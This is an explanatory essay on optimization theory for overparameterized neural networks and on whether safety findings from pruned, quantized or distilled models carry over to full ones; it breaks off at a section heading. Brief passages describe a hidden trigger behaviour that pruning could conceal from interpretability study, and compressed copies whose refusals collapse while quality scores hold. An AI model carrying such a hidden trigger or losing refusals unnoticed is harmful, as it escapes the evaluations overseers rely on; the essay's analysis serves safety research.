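# Why overparameterized networks are easier to optimize, and whether safety findings from pruned networks hold for full ones

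## Overparameterization, pruning and the question of what carries over

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most of them are weights, each of which multiplies one signal inside the network before the network adds that signal to others. Training changes the parameters in small steps until the outputs match a set of examples. Networks with many more parameters than their examples seem to require are usually easier to train than small ones. Yet after training, engineers can often delete most of the weights, a step called pruning, and lose little accuracy. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, reported that pruning can remove more than 90 percent of the parameters, and asked why we don't train the smaller, pruned network from the start. Experience in the field was that a pruned network trained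 this way learns more slowly and ends up less accurate.

A network with a tenth of the weights should be easier to analyze, so safety researchers may want to study a pruned network and apply the results to the full one. Companies may do the reverse, testing a large model and relying on the results when they release a compressed version. A property carries over between two related networks if its being true of one justifies believing that it is true of the other.

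### Loss, gradient descent and spare parameters

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. A common choice is half the squared difference between output and target, averaged over the training examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeating one update:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and the learning rate η sets the step size.

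Whether a network can reach zero loss, fitting every example exactly, depends partly on how many parameters it has. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) considers a network with D parameters and N examples with q output numbers each. An exact fit must satisfy qN equations in D unknowns. When D is smaller than qN, an exact fit does not normally exist, and the best available setting of the weights is normally unique. When D is larger, the network is overparameterized, meaning it has more parameters than it needs to fit its data exactly. For almost every dataset, the zero-loss settings, if there are any, then form a smooth surface of dimension D − qN. With a million parameters and ten thousand single-number targets, that surface has 990,000 dimensions. Training ends somewhere on this surface, where every point has the same loss.

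A model with two weights is enough to show this. The model w1·x1 + w2·x2, trained on the single input (1, 1) with target 1, has loss ½(w1 + w2 − 1)². The slope is the same for both weights, so every step changes them by the same amount. If the weights start at (0.3, 0.1), the output is 0.4, which is 0.6 short of the target. With a learning rate of 0.25, the first step raises both weights by 0.15 to (0.45, 0.25) and halves the shortfall to 0.3. The next step moves them to (0.525, 0.325) and halves the shortfall again, and the weights converge to (0.6, 0.4).

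Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 would have fitted just as well, and the starting point determines which pair gradient descent reaches. Lafon and Thomas (2021) show in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* that, for linear models in general, gradient descent ends at the solution with the smallest norm (the shortest vector of weights), plus whatever part of the starting point has no effect on the training outputs. Here the shortest solution is (0.5, 0.5). The starting point (0.3, 0.1) is the sum of (0.2, 0.2) and (0.1, −0.1), and the second piece adds nothing to the output on (1, 1), so no gradient ever changes it. Training therefore ends at (0.5, 0.5) + (0.1, −0.1) = (0.6, 0.4). On the input (1, −1), the trained model outputs 0.2, which comes entirely from the random start.

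The counting rule is a rough guide for classifiers, because they only have to get a label right. A more direct test is to shrink the network and see whether it still fits the training data. Frankle and Carbin did this with a network of 266,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits. Every version that kept at least 5 percent of the weights still reached 100 percent accuracy on the training images, so the full network had many more weights than it needed to fit them.

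Large language models, the models that safety researchers mostly worry about, typically have far more training targets than parameters, because each token of training text (a word or a piece of one) is a target to predict. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) checked 257 base models and found that the median dense model below one billion parameters trains on about 6,800 tokens per parameter. The median is 1,040 between one and ten billion parameters, and 210 between ten and a hundred billion.

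A measurement of storage capacity supports the same conclusion. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-type models on random strings, where there is nothing to learn except the strings themselves, and found that the models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that rate holds for their example of an 8-billion-parameter model, that model can store about 3.6 gigabytes. Its 15 trillion tokens of training text fill about 7 terabytes, and text cannot be compressed the roughly two-thousandfold needed to fit.

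So pretrained language models are probably not overparameterized in the strict sense, and theorems that assume spare parameters do not directly cover their pretraining. Fine-tuning, the shorter training on a small dataset that usually follows, may be different. With a vocabulary of 130,000, each token takes at most about 17 bits to specify, so a fine-tuning dataset of five million tokens contains at most about 85 million bits. The same model has a capacity of about 29 billion bits.

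### Ways to make a trained network smaller

Pruning starts from a trained network, called the dense or full network, and sets some of its weights to zero. This requires choosing a mask, a list of zeros and ones that marks which weights to remove and which to keep. The sparsity is the share of weights that are zero.

The simplest pruning rule removes the weights closest to zero. *Effective Model Pruning* (2025) traces the alternatives back to Optimal Brain Damage (1989), a method that uses second derivatives to estimate how much the loss would rise without a given weight. The simple rule tends to fail for language models. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (Wagner, Roux and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to a few internal signals that are far larger than the rest, since a small weight can matter more than a large one if it multiplies a much larger signal. Wanda, a widely used method, therefore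 scores each weight by its absolute value times the norm of the signal it multiplies, measured on a small set of calibration text.

In the two-weight model, pruning by magnitude removes w2, since 0.4 is less than 0.6. The activation-aware score also removes w2 on the training example, where both inputs equal 1. On calibration data where the second input is usually 2, the scores would be 0.6 and 0.8, so w1 would be removed instead. The same trained model can therefore yield two pruned models that depend on different inputs. *To Reason but Not to Stop*, a 2026 paper on pruned reasoning models, cites evidence that calibration data also substantially affect the quality of the result in practice, especially at high sparsity.

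Setting scattered weights to zero does not always make a network faster, so some methods remove whole units. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) lists several for language models. LLM-Pruner removes groups of connected components with low gradient-based importance scores, and ShortGPT removes layers. Sheared-LLaMA removes layers and attention heads (the components that move information between positions in the text), then resumes pretraining.

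Most pruned networks need retraining. Without w2, the two-weight model is (0.6, 0) and outputs 0.6 instead of 1. One option is to keep training the surviving weights from their current values. Another is rewinding, which resets them to their values from the start of training, or early in it, and trains them again under the mask. In the example, rewinding resets w1 to 0.3, and training then raises it to 1. The resulting model, (1, 0), has zero loss.

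Wagner and colleagues compared fine-tuning with local reconstruction as ways to repair a pruned language model. Local reconstruction trains one block of the pruned model at a time to reproduce the internal signals of the same block in the dense model. They removed half the weights of LLaMA-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. Perplexity was 9.14 after pruning alone. Fine-tuning on 131,072 text samples lowered it to 7.70 in 19 hours, while local reconstruction lowered it to 7.68 in 1.4 hours with 2,048 samples. They also found that after reconstruction, the choice of pruning rule matters less as models grow. Because quite different masks can end with nearly the same score, a mask may not mark the weights a behaviour depends on.

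Quantization keeps all the weights but stores each with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. It works in part because networks make little use of the extra precision. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, going from 16 to 32 bits per weight raised the measured capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Rounding the weights of the two-weight model to the nearest half turns (0.6, 0.4) into (0.5, 0.5). The loss stays at zero, but the output on (1, −1) drops from 0.2 to 0.

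Distillation leaves the original network, the teacher, unchanged and trains another network, the student, to reproduce its outputs. How much the student learns depends on which inputs it is trained on. If a student with two weights is trained only on the teacher's output for (1, 1), which is 1, it can end at any pair of weights that adds up to 1. If it is also trained on the output for (1, −1), which is 0.2, only (0.6, 0.4) fits both. A student with a single weight on the first coordinate cannot fit both, since it gives the same output for each input. Its best fit is 0.6, halfway between 1 and 0.2.

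### Four relations between a small network and a full one

"The small version of the model" can therefore mean different things. A network that is pruned but not retrained keeps a subset of the full network's weights. If it is retrained, it keeps the mask and perhaps the starting values, but its final weights are new. A distilled student learns from its teacher's outputs on the training inputs and need not share any of the teacher's weights. A small network trained on its own shares only the task and the data with the large one.

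| Model | Weights | Output on (1, 1) | Output on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | (0.6, 0.4) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Pruned, not retrained | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Pruned, rewound and retrained | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| One-weight student, taught on both inputs | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| One-weight network trained on its own | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Full network, rounded to halves | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |

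The boundaries are not always sharp. Local reconstruction, for example, is pruning with retraining, but it resembles distillation because the retraining targets come from the dense network. In the table, the pruned and retrained model also coincides with the small network trained on its own, but only because the model is so simple that, with one weight left, it has only one solution. In real networks the inherited starting values can make a difference, as experiments on winning tickets (pruned networks that match the dense network's accuracy when retrained from its early weights) have shown.

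### What might carry over, and in which direction

The weakest claims about a network concern its average performance, such as accuracy on a test set or perplexity on a body of text. On this measure, the full model and the retrained one both have zero loss. So does every other point on the straight line between (0.6, 0.4) and (1, 0), because the weights always add up to 1.

Many safety claims cover every input in some set, such as the claim that a model never explains how to make a nerve agent, however the user phrases the request. An average cannot establish such a claim, because a handful of failures hardly changes it. A comparison between two networks can also cover every input in a set. In the example, the outputs of the full model and the retrained one differ by 0.4 times the gap between x1 and x2, so they differ by at most 0.04 on all inputs where the gap is at most 0.1. This is a small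 residual bound, meaning a proven limit on disagreement over a stated set of inputs. On (1, −1) the gap is 2, and the outputs are 0.2 and 1, a difference of 0.8. Because the disagreement grows in proportion to the gap, it has no limit unless the gap is limited.

Claims about internal mechanism concern how a network computes its output. The full model's output depends on its second input, and the retrained model's does not. No test on inputs with x1 = x2 could reveal this difference, because the two models agree exactly on those inputs. Inspecting the retrained model would correctly show that it depends on x1 alone, but that finding would not hold for the full model.

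That mistake is an inference from the small network to the full one, and much interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside networks) reasons in the same direction. Researchers isolate a small part of a model, or train a sparse one, and hope that what they find explains the whole. But pruning could delete what they needed to know about. If the second input were a trigger for some hidden behaviour, the retrained model would show no sign of that behaviour because it no longer had it, while the full model would still respond to the trigger.

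Developers routinely evaluate a full model, then ship a compressed copy on the assumption that the results carry over. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) reports cases where the copy passed its quality checks, sometimes with better scores than the original, while its refusals of harmful requests collapsed. The paper recommends testing safety directly alongside quality, without waiting for quality to fail.

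Regulation also allows inference from one model to another. The safety chapter of the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lets a company treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, such as one that has been through the full risk assessment. To qualify, the company must foresee no materially different risk scenario, the new model must score no higher than the reference, within a small margin, on relevant light-weight benchmarks, and no known difference, for example in safety mitigations, could foreseeably raise the risk materially. A model that qualifies needs no independent external evaluation. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing the code is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

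The rule does not mention pruning, quantization or distillation, but a compressed copy would be a natural candidate for it. Such a copy could easily meet the benchmark condition, since compression seldom makes a model more capable. The condition on known differences would cover a loss of refusals, but a company that has not tested the copy's refusals may not know that any were lost.

### What two weights cannot show

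The example shows that equal loss does not imply equal behaviour or equal mechanism, but it explains little about why extra parameters make training easier. Its loss is convex, shaped like a straight valley, so gradient descent with a small enough step reaches the bottom from any starting point. It has no spurious local minima, which are settings that no small change improves although a better setting exists elsewhere. The one-weight version is just as easy to train as the two-weight version. Real networks have non-convex loss, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a method that only follows the local slope is not guaranteed in general to find the best setting. In practice gradient methods often find a setting that fits the data anyway, and this example does not explain why.

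The earlier two-weight example also understates the damage pruning can do. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* illustrates a curved case with a model whose output is the product of its two weights, again with target 1. Both (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) fit exactly, but their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), gives an output of about 1.56. The loss therefore rises above zero on the straight line between them, although a curved path keeps it at zero. Removing either weight makes the output zero, and retraining the other cannot repair that. The learning rate also matters in the curved case. Gradient descent can settle only where the valley is not too steep for its step size, so the step size helps decide which solution training finds, whereas in the earlier example the valley is equally steep everywhere.

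How often real networks resemble the forgiving example rather than the unforgiving one is an empirical question. The answer may well differ between a pruned network and a student, or between accuracy and mechanism. For a small network derived from a full one in a given way, the evidence needs to establish which findings about either network give good reason to believe the same of the other, and what someone would have to check first.

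## Convergence proofs: how extra parameters let gradient descent reach zero training loss

Classical optimization theory guarantees little for a network with a non-convex loss. As Sun (2019) explains in *Optimization for deep learning*, the standard theorem shows that the gradient shrinks to zero if the steps are small enough. Training can therefore stall at a spurious local minimum where the loss is still high. Even this theorem assumes a single upper bound on how fast the gradient can change anywhere in weight space, which neural networks don't have.

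*Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) starts from an experiment in which other researchers replaced the true labels with random ones, and gradient methods still drove the training loss to zero. Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so the explanation has to lie in the network and the training method. Having enough parameters is only part of the explanation, because it means that a perfect fit exists but not that gradient descent will find it.

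### Why convexity does not help

*Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2021) points out that the loss is generally not convex, even right next to a solution. The exact solutions form a surface whose dimension is the number of parameters p minus the number of targets n, and this surface is generally curved. If the loss were convex in some small ball, the straight line between any two solutions in the ball would consist entirely of solutions, but a curved surface does not contain all of these lines.

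In the earlier example, where the output is the product of two weights, this happens at any scale. The midpoint of the exact solutions (1.1, 0.909) and (0.909, 1.1) gives an output of about 1.009 instead of the target of 1. Moving the two solutions closer to (1, 1) shrinks the excess but never removes it.

With fewer parameters than targets, the minima are typically isolated points, and the loss is convex in a small region around each one. Overparameterized networks are easier to train, yet they lack the convexity that textbook guarantees rely on. Liu and colleagues therefore replace convexity with a different condition.

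### The PL* condition

Write e for the list of the n errors (output minus target), and take the loss to be half the sum of their squares, ½‖e‖². Summing instead of averaging only changes the scale. Let J be the table of slopes with one row per target and one column per weight, so that each entry gives the change in one output per unit change in one weight. By the chain rule,

gradient = Jᵀe

and the squared length of the gradient is

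‖gradient‖² = eᵀJJᵀe = eᵀKe, where K = JJᵀ.

The n-by-n matrix K is the tangent kernel. Its (i, j) entry is the inner product of the gradients of outputs i and j, which measures how much a step that corrects output j also moves output i.

For errors of a given length, eᵀKe is smallest when e points along the eigenvector of K with the smallest eigenvalue, λ. So eᵀKe is at least λ‖e‖², and since ‖e‖² is twice the loss,

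½‖gradient‖² ≥ λ × loss.

If λ stays above some positive number μ throughout a region, then ½‖gradient‖² ≥ μ × loss there. Liu and colleagues call this the PL* condition, after Polyak and Łojasiewicz, who studied an earlier version. Under this condition, the gradient can vanish only where the loss is zero, so the region contains no spurious local minima or plateaus.

The condition also gives a speed. To first order, a step of size η lowers the loss by η‖gradient‖². The curvature of the loss can cancel at most half of this if η is no larger than 1/β, where β is the largest curvature along the way. The remaining gain is at least (η/2)‖gradient‖², which by the PL* condition is at least ημ times the loss:

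new loss ≤ (1 − ημ) × old loss.

If ημ is 0.01, a thousand steps bring the loss below a twenty-thousandth of its starting value.

Extra parameters matter because the rank of K cannot exceed p, the number of columns of J. If p is smaller than n, some nonzero combination of errors produces no gradient, so λ is zero and the PL* condition fails for at least some sets of targets.

The two-weight model from the previous section has one training example, so K is a single number. It is 2 with both weights and 1 with only the first. At a learning rate of 0.25, each step removes half of the error with two weights and a quarter with one. This advantage comes partly from scale, because the one-weight loss is half as curved, so it allows a learning rate twice as large. At its best learning rate, either model reaches the solution in one step.

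The earlier distillation example, with targets 1 on (1, 1) and 0.2 on (1, −1), needs the extra weight to reach zero training loss. With one weight, every entry of K is 1, so its eigenvalues are 2 and 0. At the best fit, the errors are −0.4 and 0.4, and their contributions to the gradient cancel. With both weights, K has 2 in each diagonal entry and 0 elsewhere, so both eigenvalues are 2, and gradient descent reaches the exact solution (0.6, 0.4) from any starting point.

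Adding parameters beyond the bare minimum helps further. Liu and colleagues illustrate this by filling J with random numbers and examining the condition number of K, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. A large ratio means some errors shrink far more slowly than others. The average logarithm of this ratio stays below 2 log(p/(p − n + 1)) + 5. For 10,000 targets, the bound is about 22 with one more parameter than targets and about 6.4 with twice as many parameters as targets. The slopes of a real network are not random numbers, so this is only a hint of how real kernels behave.

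### Why width keeps the kernel steady

K is constant in a linear model, but in a network it changes as the weights move, so λ could fall to zero before training finishes. A proof has to rule this out, usually by bounding both how far the weights move and how much K can change over that distance.

The first limit follows from the PL* condition. The loss shrinks by a constant factor per step, so the steps shrink too, and the path has finite length. Liu and colleagues show that the condition needs to hold only in a ball around the starting weights, with a radius proportional to the initial error divided by μ, and that such a ball always contains an exact solution.

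Width supplies the second limit. In a network with one hidden layer of m units, let the output be the sum of the units' signals, each with a fixed sign, divided by √m. The slope of the output with respect to any one unit's weights is of order 1/√m. The squares of these slopes, added over m units, sum to order 1, so K does not shrink as the network gets wider. Moving one unit's weights does not change the slopes of the other units, so curvature does not add up across units and stays at order 1/√m. Moving the weights a fixed distance therefore changes K by only about 1/√m. Within the ball, the output of a wide network is close to a linear function of its weights. The resulting PL* condition is local, and *Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025) notes that it need not hold across all of weight space.

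Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the idea in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and worked out the limit of infinite width. In that limit, K stays constant throughout training and, for given data, depends only on the depth, the activation function (the nonlinear function that each unit applies) and the spread of the random starting weights. Each component of the error decays exponentially at a rate set by the corresponding eigenvalue of K.

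Du and colleagues proved a version for finite width. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and output zero otherwise, and in the main theorem only that layer's weights change during training. Each entry of K is the inner product of two inputs multiplied by the fraction of hidden units that are active on both, so K changes only when units switch on or off. In a wide network each unit's weights stay close to their starting values, so few units switch. The smallest eigenvalue of K therefore stays away from zero and the loss falls fast, which keeps the weights close to their starting values. As long as no two inputs are parallel, the training error falls exponentially to zero with high probability. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (2018) extended similar guarantees to deep networks, including convolutional ones.

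### The widths the proofs require

Du and colleagues' theorem requires a hidden layer with on the order of n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) units, where n is the number of training examples, λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. For a thousand examples, n⁶ alone is 10¹⁸. By comparison, they mention Wide ResNet, an image classifier with about 100 parameters per training example. At that ratio, a network trained on a thousand examples would have 100,000 parameters.

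Later proofs require very different hidden widths, ranging from order n to order n¹⁴ in a survey table in Jakhmola's *Gradient Flow Convergence Guarantee for General Neural Network Architectures* (2025). Bounds with a low power of n can still contain other large factors. Liu and colleagues' proof requires a width proportional to n, but also to 1/μ raised to the power 6H + 2, where H is the number of hidden layers. With three hidden layers and μ = 0.1, that factor is 10²⁰.

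These widths are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary, so narrower networks that train well do not contradict the theorems. However, a theorem that applies only to widths of at least 10¹⁸ units doesn't explain why a network with a few thousand units per layer trains.

### The objection that nothing inside the network changes

A network's hidden layers compute features, which are internal signals that represent aspects of the input. When the kernel stays constant, these features barely change from their random initial state, and training amounts to fitting a linear model on top of them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, object that this kernel regime cannot account for transfer learning, in which features learned on one task help with another. The objection also matters for safety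 research, because interpretability researchers look for structure created by training, and a network in the kernel regime would contain little of it.

Jacot and colleagues had already noted that individual activations change less as width grows, but the combined effect of these changes stays significant, so the lower layers do contribute to learning. These changes affect the network's output but don't give it new features.

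Chen and colleagues offer a stronger reply by changing how the starting weights and learning rates scale with width. They use the maximal update parametrization, or μP, under which features in every layer change substantially however wide the network is. For infinitely wide, fully connected networks with suitable smooth activation functions, they prove that the features of different training examples stay linearly independent throughout training, meaning that no example's features are a weighted sum of the others'. The update to the last layer is a sum of the examples' feature vectors, each weighted by that example's error. If training converges, this sum must be zero. Because the features are independent, every error must then be zero too, so the network has reached a global minimum.

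The proof assumes that training converges. The accompanying experiment is also small, using networks with three hidden layers, 8 to 4,096 units wide, trained on ten images of airplanes and cars. As the networks got wider, only μP kept the features both changing and diverse.

Mean-field analyses, which describe a wide network by the distribution of its hidden units' weights, also let features move far from their starting values. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) summarizes the main result for networks with one hidden layer. If the layer is wide enough and the starting weights densely cover the space of possible units, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) can converge only to a global minimum. Roughly, whenever a new kind of unit could lower the loss, some existing unit is close enough to become it. The 2026 paper extends the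 result to the activation functions GELU and SiLU and to a single attention layer. Depth is a problem for this approach because, according to Chen and colleagues, features and gradients collapse to zero in the infinite-width limit when a mean-field network has more than four layers.

The current kernel proofs show that training reaches zero loss and how fast, but only for networks that hardly learn features. The current feature-learning proofs cover more realistic training, but they guarantee zero loss only if training converges.

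### Results for general architectures

Researchers have recently tried to drop both the enormous widths and the restriction to simple networks. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) covers a broad family that includes transformers, the architecture behind most language models. The step size does not have to shrink with width, and only one layer has to be wide, with more units than the number of examples times the number of outputs per example. For 10,000 examples with ten outputs each, that layer still needs more than 100,000 units.

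Wang's proof uses the fact that an analytic function, one that a power series can represent, is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. So if K is invertible for at least one choice of inputs, it is invertible for almost every choice of weights and data. Wang also shows that gradient descent almost surely avoids the exceptions at every step.

Each step then multiplies the loss by a factor below 1, but λ may shrink during training, and the factors may approach 1. The product of infinitely many such factors can stay above zero, as in (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)…, which converges to ½. The theorem therefore guarantees only that training gets close to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Wang also proves that every stationary point outside a set of zero volume is a global minimum. Training could still approach a stationary point in that set that is not a global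 minimum, without ever entering the set.

Jakhmola makes a stronger claim, that gradient flow reaches zero loss exponentially fast in almost any architecture with at least as many parameters as targets. The argument doesn't establish this. Its convergence rate is the smallest eigenvalue over a finite training time, which could fall toward zero as that time grows. More basically, Jakhmola assumes that certain polynomials are nonzero almost everywhere without ruling out that they are zero everywhere. For example, a stack of purely linear layers meets the stated conditions and can have any number of weights, but with a single input number it can only compute a straight line, so it cannot fit three points that are not on a line. Wang's requirement that K be invertible for at least one choice of inputs excludes such cases.

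Jakhmola's experiments are still informative about the effect of parameter count. In one series, Jakhmola trained networks on 1,000 random examples with 50 outputs each, for a total of 50,000 targets, and increased the network size from about 30,000 parameters to about 200,000. The loss curves came closer to exponential decay as the networks grew.

Other recent results are local. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) proves convergence for transformers in the infinite limit when training starts from well-chosen weights, and *From Sublinear to Linear* (2025) gives a condition on the kernel of a finite-width network under which a PL inequality holds in a region of weight space. Some work on optimizers assumes the inequality. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026), for example, uses a layer-by-layer version to derive convergence rates for the Gluon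 optimizer. Those rates are guaranteed for a particular network only if it satisfies the assumption, which someone would have to check.

### Networks with slightly too few parameters

Pretrained language models usually have fewer parameters than training targets, so K has zero eigenvalues and the argument above fails. For such "almost over-parameterized" systems, Liu and colleagues propose a relaxed condition that requires the PL* inequality to hold only while the loss is above some threshold ε. Gradient descent then reaches a loss below ε at the same exponential rate, which may be enough in practice because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum.

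The idea is plausible because the gradient vanishes only if the whole error lies in directions that K cannot correct, and early in training much of the error may lie in directions that it can. But it is a conjecture that many large systems behave this way, and we cannot confirm it from the kernel's smallest eigenvalue, which is zero from the start.

### Which solution training reaches

In the kernel regime, the proofs also show which solution training finds. The network behaves like a linear model in its weights, so gradient descent ends at the zero-loss weights closest to the initial ones, and the kernel also determines the outputs on new inputs. Outside that regime, the theorems give little information about which of the many zero-loss solutions training finds.

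Du and colleagues note that in a wide network with one hidden layer, gradient descent reaches zero training loss whether it trains only the hidden layer or only the output layer, but it learns a different function in each case.

Counting parameters also doesn't explain why pruned networks have tended to train poorly from scratch, because a pruned network can still have more weights than targets. Its kernel may have a much smaller λ, or training may run into obstacles far from the initial weights, where the wide-network proofs no longer apply.

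## Exact analyses and computer searches: what extra width does to bad local minima

Convergence proofs follow the path of gradient descent. Researchers have also studied where the loss surface has spurious minima (often called bad local minima) and what happens to them as a network gets wider. The best understood case is simple enough to calculate exactly.

### Students and teachers

In the teacher-student setting, a fixed network produces the targets and a second network of the same type learns to match them. The teacher is a mathematical device with simple, known weights, unlike the teacher in distillation. The teacher has M hidden ReLU units and the student has K (here K is not the tangent kernel). Each network's output is the sum of its units' signals, so the only adjustable weights are those leading into the student's hidden units. The inputs are random vectors with Gaussian coordinates,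 and the loss is half the squared difference between the two outputs, averaged over all possible inputs.

A student with K = M can match the teacher exactly by copying its weights, and one with K > M has more units than it needs for a perfect fit. Because the inputs are unlimited, no finite student has as many parameters as targets, so the kernel argument for fast convergence does not apply.

In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) searched for spurious minima by running gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points for each pair of sizes up to 20 units. They collected the runs that stopped at a loss clearly above zero. A stalled run could be on a very flat slope, so they checked each candidate with exact arithmetic. If a point has a nearly zero gradient, upward curvature in every direction, and curvature that can't change too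 quickly, then the loss is higher everywhere on a small sphere around it than at the point itself, so a local minimum must lie inside the sphere.

When the trained network has as many units as the teacher (K = M), spurious minima provably exist for every size from 6 to 20. These minima trapped 0.3 percent of runs at 6 units, 34.6 percent at 10 and 94 percent at 20. Adding one unit (K = M + 1) helped a lot but did not remove them. They still trapped 0.1 percent of runs with an 8-unit teacher and 49.1 percent with a 19-unit teacher. With two or more extra units, the search found no spurious minima.

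In the minimum they found for six units, five student units each nearly copy one teacher unit. The sixth points partly away from the remaining teacher unit, with a weight of −0.60 in that direction where it should have 1. The other five compensate with a weight of 0.31 each in that direction. The student is stuck at a loss of about 0.025, but it has learned most of the task, since always answering with the teacher's average output would give a loss of about 1.02.

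### Discrete loss levels and 10,000 runs

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, explain these minima in more detail. With Gaussian inputs, the loss depends only on the inner products of the student's weight vectors with each other and with the teacher's. Huang and colleagues wrote exact equations for how these inner products change during training and looked for points where they stop changing. They assumed that some student units are anti-aligned, like the sixth unit above, and the rest are aligned. For K = M, this assumption leaves 11 equations.

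The loss at a spurious minimum depends on the number of anti-aligned units, and each number gives a different value, so these minima occur at discrete loss levels. Final losses in simulated training cluster at these levels. Training stops there because, once the aligned units have compensated for an anti-aligned unit, turning that unit around would at first increase the error.

Huang and colleagues then simulated training from 10,000 random starting points for a teacher with 17 units. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with each number of anti-aligned units. Zero means the student found an exact solution.

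| Anti-aligned units | K = 17 | K = 18 | K = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.09 | 59.29 | 99.63 |
| 1 | 27.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 29.05 | 2.10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 18.94 | 10.83 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 7.55 | 8.99 | 0.00 |

The columns for K = 17 and K = 18 add up to less than 100 because some runs fall outside these classes. The figure for K = 19 is less certain than it looks, because in the same paper's comparison of training methods, plain gradient descent succeeds in only 77.5 percent of runs at this size. It succeeds in 99.5 percent if the output weights are trained too.

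With one extra unit, the minima with a single anti-aligned unit disappear, but those with two or more remain. Even with two extra units, 36 of the 10,000 runs ended with two or three anti-aligned units, so the earlier search may have missed some rare minima.

One extra unit also helps less as the task grows. With K = M + 1, the share of runs that reach an exact solution falls from 99.7 percent for a teacher with 8 units to 44 percent for one with 19, so a fixed number of extra units is probably not enough for tasks of every size.

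Spare units also need to be free to shrink. Huang and colleagues tried a version of gradient descent that keeps every unit's weight vector at a fixed length. With K = 19 and M = 17, even the best runs ended at a loss of about 0.355, because the student could not shrink its two spare units to zero.

### Why a duplicated unit opens a way out

A small example with a smooth activation shows how an extra unit can help. The student has one hidden unit that squares its signal, so its output is v(w1·x1 + w2·x2)², and all three weights are adjustable. The target is x1² + 3x2², and the training inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1).

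At v = 3 and (w1, w2) = (1, 0), the student outputs 3x1². Its errors on the four inputs are 2, −3, −1 and −1, which gives a loss of 7.5. This minimum is spurious because an output of about 3.67x2² has a loss of only 0.83. Tilting the unit slightly toward x2, to (1, 0.1), raises the loss to 7.71. The tilt adds some of the missing x2² term, but it also adds an unwanted x1·x2 term, which raises the loss by more than the x2² term lowers it.

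Now replace the unit with two copies, each with half the output weight. The output is still 3x1², and the gradient is still zero. But the two copies can tilt in opposite directions:

1.5(x1 + 0.1x2)² + 1.5(x1 − 0.1x2)² = 3x1² + 0.03x2²

The unwanted terms cancel, and the loss falls to 7.35. The spurious minimum is now a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some directions lead downhill. The two-unit student can also fit the target exactly, which the one-unit student could not do.

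Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, work out the general rule for smooth activations. Suppose one copy gets a share α of the output weight and the other gets 1 − α. If the copies move apart by a small distance s along a direction u, in proportions that cancel the first-order change in the output, then

change in loss ≈ ½ s² α(1 − α) uᵀHu

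The matrix H, called the inner Hessian, adds up the errors on the training examples, weighted by how sharply the unit's response curves. In the narrow network, moving the unit also changes the output to first order, which can raise the loss by more than a negative uᵀHu lowers it. The two copies avoid this increase.

If uᵀHu is negative for some directions u and positive for others, every way of sharing the output weight gives a saddle. If it is positive for all directions, the point remains a local minimum for every α between 0 and 1, so duplicating a unit doesn't always remove a local minimum.

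For the ReLU students above, Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) proved in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* that splitting a suitable unit always opens an escape from a spurious minimum, provided that the lengths of the student's weight vectors add up to at most M. They could not prove that every spurious minimum meets this condition, but all those they found in experiments with 6 to 100 units did. Huang and colleagues tested the escape directly by adding an inactive unit at a spurious minimum and nudging the weights at random. The student moved away from the minimum, while one without the extra unit returned to it.

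The theorem covers only minima copied from a narrower network. According to Huang and colleagues, the minima that survive at K = M + 1 exist only in the wider network, so the theorem does not cover them.

Extra units also make the loss less well behaved near the exact solutions. Safran and colleagues proved that the loss is strongly convex around each exact solution when K = M. This convexity disappears when K > M, as it generally does in overparameterized networks, and here the PL* condition fails too. Two units that share a teacher unit's direction can tilt in opposite ways with almost no effect on the output, so the gradient that would correct them is very small. In this setting, extra units help by removing bad local minima, though convergence near a solution may be slower.

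### Finite datasets, with and without weight decay

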